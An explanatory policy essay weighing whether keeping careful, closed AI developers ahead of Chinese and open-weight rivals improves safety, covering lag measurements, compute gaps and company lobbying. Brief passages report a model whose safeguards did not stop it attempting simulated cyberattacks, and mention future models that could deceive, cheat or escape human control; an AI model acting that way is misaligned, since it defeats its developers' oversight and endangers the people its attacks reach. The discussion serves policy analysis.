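# Keeping closed AI models ahead as a safety strategy, and what racing costs

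## Who is ahead of whom, and by how much?

Since 2023, several AI companies and policy advocates have argued that AI safety depends on whether careful developers who keep control of their models stay ahead of developers who are less careful, who publish their models for anyone to use, or who answer to authoritarian governments. This is the lead argument. The related China-lead argument judges a policy by whether it keeps the United States ahead of China in AI. Critics reply that both arguments encourage racing, in which a company develops or releases AI faster than it otherwise would because a rival might get there first.

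Both arguments assume a lead exists. Its size depends on which developers one compares and on which test. In July 2026, analysts' estimates of how far the same Chinese model trailed the best American ones ranged from a couple of weeks to about half a year.

### The terms

A language model consists mostly of its weights (or parameters), the billions or trillions of numbers set during training. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and other people can use the model only through a service the developer controls. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it and alter it. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the owner of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model, but making the weights public permanently removes those options and often lets users undo the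 training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

The frontier is the level of the most capable models in existence at a given time. Most published measurements count only released models, so they can understate it. A lead is how far one developer or group is ahead of another, usually measured in the months the follower needs to catch up. The same gap is the follower's lag.

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to give it some of the stronger model's abilities. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of doing this with American models, though analysts also see other reasons for the companies' progress. Export controls are government limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment abroad, here mainly to China.

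### Four different gaps

"The lead" can mean the lead of closed models over open-weight ones, of American developers over Chinese ones, of one American company over another, or of a company's internal models over its released ones. These gaps differ in size and can move in opposite directions.

Most of the strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, but "open" and "Chinese" are not the same thing. Alibaba for a long time offered its largest Qwen models only as a cloud service, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, lists Qwen3-Max (September 2025) as closed. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4 are American and open-weight. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks the Chinese companies opened their models because they needed adoption, attention and feedback, especially from developers in the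 San Francisco Bay Area. On his account, their basic aim is much the same as Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

Even a Chinese open-weight model may stay closed for its first few weeks. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it evaluated the model's safety with outside security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026).

The American lead is also narrower than the phrase implies. Lambert's July 2026 ranking of developers put only two American companies, Anthropic and then OpenAI, ahead of Moonshot. SpaceXAI came fourth, and Z.ai ranked above both Meta and Google DeepMind. Such rankings change fast. By October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had drawn level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one widely used index, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Amazon was slower, taking 177 days to match Anthropic's earlier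 Claude Fable 5 with its Ergo model, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

AI companies also have models that outsiders cannot test. According to Noah Smith's newsletter, Noahpinion, Anthropic's Mythos finished training in January 2026, went into internal use in February and came out as a preview in April. That three-month delay is about as long as some estimates of the entire lag between open and closed models. Anthropic has also said that it has better models than Mythos in-house. Comparing released models therefore understates the distance to the best existing model, and the measured gap can shrink because an American company held back its newest model for longer, rather than because of Chinese progress.

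### Turning scores into months

The basic way to measure a lead is to give both sides' models the same tests and count how many months earlier the leader first had a model that scored as well as the follower's. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calls this the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. It is a forecast and much less certain, but it is arguably what people want to know when they ask how long a lead will last.

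Companies release models at intervals, so the follower's score nearly always falls between the scores of two of the leader's models. An analyst can report the release dates of those two models as a range, or fit a smooth curve to each side's past scores and measure the gap between the curves. The curves depend less on when a particular model happened to be released, but they also hide real breaks in the trend.

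Then someone has to combine many tests into one number. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does it with item response theory, a method from educational testing. Each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope a, each model gets a capability C, and the expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it, and a steep slope means the benchmark sharply separates models of similar ability. Epoch fits all these values at once, so it can place two models on the same scale even if they weren't tested on exactly the same benchmarks. The testing firm Artificial Analysis instead gives each benchmark in its Intelligence Index a fixed weight. By scaling01's count, 58% of the total weight falls on agent tasks and short coding problems, which makes the index a better guide to everyday usefulness than to general ability.

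Gaps in points don't convert reliably into months either. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 ECI points a year since September 2024. At that rate, an 8-point gap is a lag of nearly seven months. But Epoch's comparison of open and closed models since January 2026 found an average gap of 8 points and an average lag of only four months. Epoch's lag is presumably shorter because it matched models by date instead of dividing the gap by the long-run trend.

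The measured gap probably depends most on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models 4 to 6 months behind on tests whose questions are public and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. A developer can train towards a public test, deliberately or not. The results in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), fit that explanation. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%. On PortBench, CAISI's unpublished programming test, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%.

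Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro, from April 2026, trails closed models vary widely by method. The blogger yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, matched it by Artificial Analysis score to a closed model released 2.2 months earlier. AISI's short cybersecurity tasks put it 5 months behind. CAISI (2026) estimated a lag of about 8 months using a broader set of tests, some of them private.

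### Estimates up to the summer of 2026

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were three months behind the best models. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) raised that estimate to four months in May 2026. Epoch AI also estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. Every model at the frontier in that period was American. The open-weight and Chinese estimates are compatible because they cover different years and different groups of developers.

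CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, which implies a lag of about six months. In cybersecurity, CAISI found it similar to a model only four months older. AISI estimates that the lag in cybersecurity is 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for the open models it tested through most of 2025. Over roughly the same period, Epoch's measure of the general lag grew slightly.

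Most of these sources have a stake in the answer. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls. Z.ai placed its own GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability, which would make the lag about two months or less. In September, Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (2026) reported a four-month estimate from Mozilla, which has long promoted open software. The state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference at around 3 percent, which cannot be converted into months without knowing the test behind it.

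### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. At 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model to date. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored it at 57 points, third behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and about level with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. K3 cost an average of $0.94 per task, around half the price of Opus 4.8. It ranked first, ahead of Fable 5, when people judged web pages built by models. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), published the day after K3's release, noted that American industry leaders and policymakers had until then taken comfort in estimates that the US was six to 12 months ahead.

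K3 did worse on other tests. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* (2026), it solved about 39% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models solve close to 90%. On the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot had published its own results, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 and Fable 5 on 12. As scaling01 pointed out, the 35 included no tests of cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and little serious mathematics.

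The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by the two government institutes, compares K3 with other models at carrying out cyberattacks. In one test, models had to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. K3 never managed to run its own code on the target in 41 tries, while the strongest models did so in 20 of 41 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. K3 was plainly behind on these tests, which matter more to an argument about safety than attractive web pages do.

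Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, said China had caught up with the US, in a report covered by Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* (2026). In *On Kimi K3* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz warned against overestimating the model, which he said probably did better on benchmarks than in practice.

| Who | Basis | Months behind |
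|---|---|---|
| Flanders-China | Headline figure | "Couple of weeks" |
| scaling01 | Artificial Analysis index, nearest US models | 1.2–1.6 |
| scaling01 | Artificial Analysis index, fitted trend | 2.9 |
| Interconnects | Overall judgement | 3–5 |
| scaling01 | ECI, nearest US models | 4.4–5.3 |
| thezvi | Overall judgement | At least 4, best guess 6 |
| scaling01 | ECI, fitted trend | 6.1 |

scaling01 projected a longer gap, with Chinese models matching Mythos Preview about 11 months after its April release, or about eight and a half months if Moonshot kept to its own trend. The same article suggests that K3 seemed to catch up partly because Anthropic and OpenAI were holding back their strongest models, unsure about the legality of releasing them. The ECI estimate that K3 was four to six months behind looks like the safest, given how weak the model was at mathematics and at attacking software.

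In October Moonshot followed with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Willison reported an Artificial Analysis score of 55, ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 (both 53) and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 (58). No open-weight model had come so close to the top. By December 4 EconoTimes gave the model's score as 46 to 47, 11 or 12 points behind the leading closed models. The model had not changed, which suggests that Artificial Analysis had revised its index, as it does from time to time, so the two sets of scores are not comparable. Still, a measured gap that can go from 3 points to 11 in six weeks is a poor basis for a policy that has to last for years.

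### The gap in computing power

Computing power, or compute, is where the American advantage is largest. Epoch AI's database gives the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that went into training individual models:

| Model | Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI (US, closed) | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI (US, closed) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative |
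| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba (China, closed) | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Speculative |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot (China, open) | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Likely |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI (US, open) | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | Confident |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek (China, open) | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Likely |

Epoch estimates that GPT-5 took about 11 times as much compute to train as Kimi K2.5, and Grok 4 about 120 times as much as DeepSeek-V3.2. Epoch doesn't sell models, so it has less at stake than the developers do, but its American figures are rough guesses because the companies keep these numbers secret. The compute for OpenAI's open-weight model falls within the range of the Chinese models, so part of the difference is between closed and open models rather than between countries. Compute also doesn't translate directly into ability. DeepSeek-V3.2 came out five months after Grok 4 and scored within one point of it on the Epoch Capabilities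 Index (ECI).

These figures cover single training runs. They leave out experiments and the chips that serve customers, for which the evidence is mostly anecdotal. On a visit to Moonshot, Lambert joked that an average OpenAI researcher might have a few thousand H100s' worth of compute, which shocked the researchers there (the H100 is an Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit for measuring compute). Lambert has built open models and favours them, so a story about Chinese labs working with less compute supports his position. Moonshot also has a reason to stress efficiency, and says that K3 gets about 2.5 times as much out of a given amount of compute as Kimi K2 did.

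Chinese developers have also rented American chips in third countries, which counts of chips inside China miss. In November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to close that route by requiring a licence to ship American chips to any data centre abroad that provides Chinese firms with more than about 750 H100s' worth of capacity, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*. Citing unnamed sources, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Nvidia chips abroad had been crucial to developing Moonshot's K3, and that the company expects its usual six months between major releases to stretch to 12 or more if it loses all overseas computing. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible lag at up to nine months.

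## Why would a lead make AI safer?

A lead, whether four months or fourteen, makes AI safer only if someone careful holds it and uses it. The argument for keeping a lead therefore depends on five premises, each of which could be false even if the others are true.

1. Powerful AI is coming whoever builds it. If it isn't, a careful developer could lower the risk by staying out, and by joining in would bring the danger closer. The premise can also be half true: AI may be coming anyway, but arrive sooner because one more well-funded company is building it.
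2. Some developers are more careful than others, and the careful ones can get in front. Otherwise it makes no difference to safety who leads. A careless developer with a long lead might even be worse than several careless ones running level, because nobody else would have a model good enough to defend against its mistakes.
3. A lead gives the careful developer spare time. This can fail even when the lead is real, because analysts often measure the lead of a country, while the decision to delay a model belongs to a company. An American company that is a year ahead of every Chinese rival may be two weeks ahead of another American one.
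4. The developer spends the time on safety. If it doesn't, the lead brings earlier products and more revenue but no extra care. Every month of delay also comes off the lead, so a developer that values its lead has a standing reason not to spend it.
5. The lead lasts long enough to matter. If rivals catch up before the leader finishes its safety work, or before anyone has put that work to use, the leader has only postponed the danger. A short lead can still do some good if the leader publishes its safety methods and the followers adopt them.

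### From working at the frontier to staying ahead

Early versions of the argument required much less than a long lead. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gave research reasons for people worried about AI to build it anyway. The most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level, and some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how a method's results change as models grow. If future models are very dangerous, convincing evidence of that will probably have to come from large models too.

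Anthropic admitted that this creates a difficult trade-off, since research meant to improve safety could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. It had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company began deploying Claude only once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. Its own example of caution was therefore a decision not to use a lead. Anthropic counted competitive races between companies or nations among the dangers, and it didn't ask for a lead over China.

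Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a similar case for careful AI companies at about the same time. He compared AI development to a race through a minefield where one mine can endanger every racer. Careful developers have to move fast enough that other people's systems can't overpower them, but slowly enough not to cause a disaster themselves. A careful company could earn money to fund alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, and could develop safety practices for others to copy. With a lead of several months, it could have its first roughly human-level systems do a huge amount of alignment research before anyone else had such systems.

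Karnofsky thought that such a company would not have to speed up the field much, so long as it released nothing more advanced than its competitors already had. Even so, he considered helping AI companies the trickiest of his proposals and the one with the most potential for harm. He pointed out that until AI is dangerous enough to threaten humanity, a company can nearly always argue that it must move fast now to stay relevant later. Karnofsky disclosed that his wife is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic, and he has since joined the company.

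Karnofsky returned to the first premise in a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. According to Wiblin, the interviewer, Karnofsky strongly rejects the common picture of AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would like to slow down but feels forced to race. Karnofsky argued that if Anthropic slowed down, its rivals would welcome the better chance of winning. That is a good reason to doubt that one company's slowing down would lead others to do the same, but it doesn't settle whether one company's progress makes the others go faster. The second question matters more for a company in the lead.

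Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a much more demanding version of the argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and produce systems vastly smarter than humans within months. He argued that developers might have to delay for six months during it to make sure their systems were safe, or devote a large part of their computing power to alignment. A two-year lead would give them time to do so, but with only a two-month lead they would almost certainly race on, for fear of China's own intelligence explosion.

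Aschenbrenner dismissed a safety treaty as fanciful. He argued that a government that took AI seriously enough to sign one would also realise that being months behind might mean being behind for good, and would be tempted to cheat. He therefore saw a healthy lead for an alliance of democracies as the main hope for safety, "perhaps the only" one. In 2023 Anthropic had wanted to be close to the best models to study them, whereas Aschenbrenner thought safety depended on how far the alliance was ahead of its nearest hostile rival.

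### What a lead could buy

The most obvious use of a lead is more testing. In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, imagined that the US was two years ahead of China and spent six months of that making its systems safe. It would still be 18 months ahead. With a two-month lead, the same delay would put it four months behind. The American lead over Kimi K3 was probably four to six months, so a six-month delay would have used up all of it. This arithmetic is rough, because followers who learn from the leader's models may slow down when the leader does. But it explains why people who want to use a lead for safety talk about leads of years.

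A country can lengthen its lead by speeding up or by holding its rival back. Amodei told ChinaTalk that speeding up leaves less time to be careful, while export controls widen the gap without reducing that time. He still expected to need some acceleration, and he acknowledged that the whole plan might be futile.

The extra time a lead provides is also of little use if nobody knows what to do with it. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive, cheat or act coherently in the world, so researchers could learn little from them about those dangers. He now thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, and has proposed pacing for that reason. If he is right, the lead that American companies held in 2023 did little for safety at the time,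 and its value depends on how much of it remains once models are dangerous enough to be worth studying.

A leading developer can also let defenders use a new capability first. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and chain them together without human help. It gave the model only to selected partners, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, reports that Firefox's developers, with access to the model, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. The paper also argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to penetrate American infrastructure.

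The Firefox result is probably the most concrete evidence for the lead argument, but it depends on defenders fixing problems faster than rivals catch up. A software company can send out a patch within days, even if some users take months to install it. If a model helped people design pathogens, a few months' notice might not be enough to develop and distribute a vaccine. The leader could also use its head start to exploit the flaws it finds, and its own government may want to do so.

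The leader may also have more say over the rules. Anthropic expects the political systems that produce the most advanced AI to shape the norms for AI everywhere. It argues that a commanding lead attracts allies, who enlarge both the market for American AI and the coalition that sets the rules, and that this coalition strengthens the lead. Situational Awareness argues more bluntly that the United States should use its lead to enforce safety norms on the rest of the world. Either way, the leader must have good norms to spread, and a country that had put off regulating its companies to stay ahead would not have many to offer.

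Aschenbrenner also hoped to use the lead in a negotiation. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer China a deal, promising not to interfere in its affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) in return for safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous systems. The model is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, in which the US offered other countries help with civilian nuclear technology if they joined. The precedent is not very close, because when the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, the Soviet Union had had the bomb for almost two decades, and the two superpowers backed the treaty as armed rivals rather than as winner and loser. Situational Awareness also warns that a country about to lose might instead try to disable the leader's computing clusters while it still could.

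Anthropic makes a milder claim. It supports talks with Chinese experts about AI safety and thinks those talks are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large advantage.

A lead might also prevent a neck-and-neck race. Amodei told ChinaTalk that if the US and China were level at every stage, it would be rational for both to keep pushing ahead because so much economic and military value was at stake. Opponents of American safety laws had argued that China would jump ahead if the US slowed itself down, and Amodei called that argument "absolutely correct". On this view, a lead would let the US regulate AI without falling behind.

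But American companies also compete closely with one another, and a longer lead over China doesn't change that by itself. OpenAI and Anthropic could be two years ahead of China and still feel the same pressure from each other. Amodei answered that a single law can bind all the American companies, so that each can be careful knowing that the others must be too. The third premise then holds with a condition, since the national lead gives a company spare time only if the government passes such a law.

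### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

The *2028* paper, which Anthropic published on May 14, 2026, contains the company's fullest version of the China-lead argument. Most of it is about computing power. Anthropic says Chinese companies have excellent researchers, plenty of data and cheap energy, but not enough chips. The paper cites an analysis of company roadmaps in which Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, produces 4% as much total processing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese companies have still stayed close by smuggling American chips or using them in foreign data centres, and by distilling American models through thousands of fraudulent accounts. If the US and its allies stopped both, Anthropic thinks they may be able to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

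In the first of the two scenarios, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028, and the lead is growing. When an American company makes an advance as large as Mythos Preview was, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use the extra time to set rules, and the United States has more leverage to bring Beijing into talks on AI governance.

In the second scenario, the US government leaves the loopholes open or relaxes the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up for this by adopting AI faster in its economy, army and security services. Cheaper Chinese models running in Huawei and Alibaba data centres win customers around the world, especially in poorer countries.

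The second scenario is uncomfortably close to the situation in the summer of 2026, when Chinese models were also a few months behind. The proposed lead is two to six times as long as Kimi K3's probable lag, and most of the range is above 14 months, the longest lag Epoch AI has measured since 2023. Anthropic doesn't show how it calculated the figure. China's chip shortage is real, and it could become a greater handicap as AI systems do more of the research, because more computing power would then also speed up algorithmic progress. But by that summer the American controls had been in place for more than three years without producing a lead of that size. Anthropic may be right to blame the loopholes, but its forecast then depends on enforcement working much better than before.

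The paper's main safety claim is that close competition discourages caution. Anthropic argues that if Chinese companies are level or just behind, companies in both countries will probably feel more pressure to release models quickly without prudent testing, and governments may hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. This is plausible, and Anthropic is in a position to know about such pressure. However, the evidence the paper then gives is about Chinese developers testing less and refusing fewer harmful requests than American ones. This bears on whether the leader is more careful than the follower, but it doesn't show that American companies would test more if their lead were longer, or that a 12-month lead would ease the pressure more than a six-month one.

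Nobody in the favourable scenario uses up the lead, either. It keeps growing, which is hard to reconcile with companies stopping for months to test their models. Anthropic asks policymakers to tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, act against distillation, and promote exports of American AI. These measures would all help Anthropic against its Chinese competitors, but none would require a company to use the extra time for safety. The paper argues for having a lead but says much less about how a lead would make companies more careful. Amodei took up that question in the autumn, when he began to argue for pacing.

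It is also unclear how long the lead would have to last. Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, and describes an ongoing contest for advantage instead. Amodei had been more definite with ChinaTalk, placing the critical period in 2026 and 2027, or 2030 at the latest. He conceded that China would probably catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years, but thought that was too far off to matter. A country can plan to use up its lead by the end of a critical period, but if the contest has no end, it always has a reason to save the lead for later.

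### Safe for whom?

"Safer" refers to two aims in this argument. One is to prevent accidents and misuse, such as a developer losing control of a system or a criminal using it to build a weapon. The other is to keep authoritarian governments from using AI to dominate the world or their own citizens.

For the second aim, Anthropic argues that dictators have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that powerful AI could remove that limit. Situational Awareness describes a more extreme version, in which a ruler with a perfectly obedient robotic army and police no longer needs to fear a coup or an uprising and could stay in power indefinitely. The danger doesn't require the AI to malfunction, and it would be just as bad, or worse, if the AI did exactly what its owner wanted.

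A lead can therefore serve one of these aims without serving the others. If American companies stayed two years ahead by cutting their testing to a minimum, they would keep China from dominating but make accidents more likely. If closed American models stayed well ahead of American open-weight ones, that might limit misuse while doing nothing to prevent Chinese dominance. If a very careful Chinese company led, that could help prevent accidents but make authoritarian dominance more likely. Aschenbrenner's fear of unchecked power also applies to some degree to a democratic government, and he relied on the American constitutional tradition to guard against that danger.

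Slowing down for safety also uses up the lead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Amodei argued that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as American companies lead Chinese ones. Companies can use that lead for safety work, but once it is gone, the fear of Chinese dominance takes priority, however dangerous the models have become.

Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, thinks Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control but treating China's AI as an obedient tool of the state. This isn't quite fair to Amodei, who lists two separate dangers: Chinese developers may lose control of their systems, and if they don't, China may use them to dominate democracies. The criticism is stronger when applied to the US, because if nobody yet knows how to control such systems reliably, an American lead doesn't ensure that the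 US will control them. Bauschard also asks what the US is supposed to lead in, since it could have the better model while China has more AI in its factories, and only a difference in what each side can do would decide a conflict.

### The race to the top

Anthropic has another account of how being at the frontier improves safety, even without a large lead. In a race to the top, one company adopts a safety practice and its competitors come under pressure to match it. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explained that the aim is to show that responsible practices are possible and to use market-like forces to spread them, rather than to finish a safe system before careless developers finish a dangerous one.

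Amodei's main example is hiring. When candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few do, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. Karnofsky said in the interview with 80,000 Hours that a company at the frontier can also develop safety measures cheap enough for others to adopt, try out policies that governments might later require, and publish data on what AI can do.

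The race to the top works much better within one country than between two. Amodei told ChinaTalk that among American companies, a careful company makes careless ones look bad and gives regulators a reason to go after them, so even the threat of a law improves behaviour. No regulator has authority over both the US and China. He would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods, but he had no way to pressure it to do so. The race to the top therefore can't replace the argument for keeping a lead over China, and Anthropic uses both.

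Amodei acknowledges that although the leading company can pull others upward with more force in a race to the top, "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's six-year record justifies the strategy despite many mistakes, and says the company has several times given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Anthropic induces its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards "the top". That is a bad trade if, as Mowshowitz believes, even Anthropic's practices are woefully inadequate. Amodei also grants that a company can improve others' practices when it isn't leading, so it could get much of the benefit from second place. This objection seems to merit a better answer than Amodei's essay gives. For a lead to make AI safer, the extra influence that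 comes with being first has to outweigh the extra acceleration, and nobody has measured either.

Rivals are also slow to copy safety practices. In September 2023, Anthropic published its safety framework, which sets out the tests and safeguards a model needs before the company develops it further or releases it. Meta published one 17 months later. Competition pushes companies to fix faults that customers notice, such as unreliable answers, sometimes within days, but customers have much less reason to reward a company for guarding against a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Even a practice that most companies adopt may not be enough if a single holdout can do great harm, so a race to the top needs to be backed by binding rules.

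Even if other companies quickly adopted safety practices like Anthropic's, that would not prove Anthropic caused them to. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have safety frameworks much like Anthropic's, but *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026), an analysis written mainly for investors, points out that all of these companies faced similar pressure from regulators. Dubach proposes comparing how fast safety practices and capabilities spread, and judges that capabilities have been spreading faster. The few available numbers support this. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models take about four months to match the best closed ones. Meta took more than four times as long to follow Anthropic in publishing a safety framework, which it could presumably have written in a few weeks.

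## How have AI companies used the China-lead argument since 2023?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia have all told the US government that America must stay ahead of China in AI, but each draws a conclusion from this that would help its own business. OpenAI argues that American states shouldn't regulate its most powerful models and that it needs the right to train on copyrighted work. Anthropic argues that the US should sell China fewer chips, while Nvidia argues that it should sell China more.

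### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI, then still a non-profit laboratory, warned that the last stage of work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) might become a race with no time for safety precautions. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any other project that shared its values, cared about safety and came close to building AGI first. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

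The promise fits the lead argument well, because if safety depends on a careful developer being in front, a second one close behind mostly adds pressure. But the Charter also committed OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge, on the grounds that policy work and safety advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. It also left OpenAI to judge whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to deserve its help.

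OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from February 2023, still listed the company's 2018 promise to help one careful project finish first among its protections against a race late in AGI development. There is no public sign that OpenAI ever applied the promise to anyone, and the new principles it published in April 2026 left it out (Euronews, 2026). That month its chief executive, Sam Altman, also warned against letting any single project hold the technology. He compared AGI to a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and wrote that the only solution was to share the technology widely so that nobody has the ring.

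### Altman's "democratic AI"

In May 2023, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a federal agency should license the most capable models. By the following summer, he was asking Washington for different things. His Washington Post article of July 25, 2024 described a choice between an AI future led by the United States and its allies and one led by authoritarian governments. He called control of AI the "urgent question of our time" (Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*). He predicted that authoritarian governments with a lead in AI would keep its benefits for themselves, force American and other companies to hand over user data, and build new tools for spying and cyberattacks (quoted in OODA Loop, 2024).

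Altman invoked the fear of authoritarian dominance, and his requests were mostly about growth and security. The extracts in *A democratic vision for artificial intelligence must prevail over an authoritarian one* include requests for stronger security to keep the American-led coalition ahead in current and future models, public-private partnerships to build infrastructure, and a clear policy on trade in AI. The infrastructure would give American companies more computing power, which OpenAI needed as much as anyone. In *What Sam Altman wants from Washington*, GZERO Media also detected an undertone that the government should trust the industry to regulate itself. Altman told Axios (2024) that he was grateful for what the White House and Congress were doing but didn't see the seriousness the situation called for.

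### OpenAI's requests of March 2025

OpenAI's requests became much more specific after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons step by step before answering. In March, OpenAI submitted advice for the White House's AI Action Plan. Lehane (2025), the company's vice president of global affairs, wrote in the submission that R1 was no better than several American models but showed that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing". He added that China's Communist Party was determined to overtake the US by 2030.

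The submission's first request was for protection from state laws. Lehane counted 781 AI-related bills introduced by state legislators that year, and argued that such laws help China because states can enforce them much more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. He proposed that companies that voluntarily shared information with the federal government and let it test their models would get liability protections and exemption from state rules on the security of frontier models. He cited California's SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed in 2024, as an example of such rules. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm.

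OpenAI's request matters for the lead argument because Amodei's answer to competition among American companies was that one law can bind them all. OpenAI used the Chinese threat to argue against state laws that might have done this, and proposed a voluntary federal scheme instead. The complaint about dozens of different state laws is reasonable, and a single federal standard would address it. But if that standard is optional, a careful company still has to worry that a careless one will skip the testing and release first.

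Lehane also asked the government to protect companies' ability to train on copyrighted material under fair use, the American legal doctrine that allows some copying without permission. He argued that Chinese developers would use the material whatever the law said, and that if American companies couldn't, "the race for AI is effectively over". The New York Times had sued OpenAI over this practice in December 2023, so the company had a lot of money at stake. It's plausible that Chinese developers would ignore the law, but the claim that the race would be over is an exaggeration, or at least Lehane didn't support it, since the copyright proposal never discusses paying for the data. Paying would raise American companies' costs, but they could still use the material unless the owners refused to sell.

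OpenAI wanted to keep strict chip controls on China and loosen those on most other countries. In January 2025 the Commerce Department had issued the diffusion rule, which divided the world into three tiers with different access to American chips. OpenAI proposed moving many more countries into the top tier and removing the caps on how much computing power countries could buy. Countries in the top tier would keep Huawei's chips and certain Chinese models out of their data centres. The policy would have given OpenAI a larger market with fewer Chinese competitors. Lehane also asked for tax credits and loans for data centres, faster permits, and quicker approval of AI products for government use.

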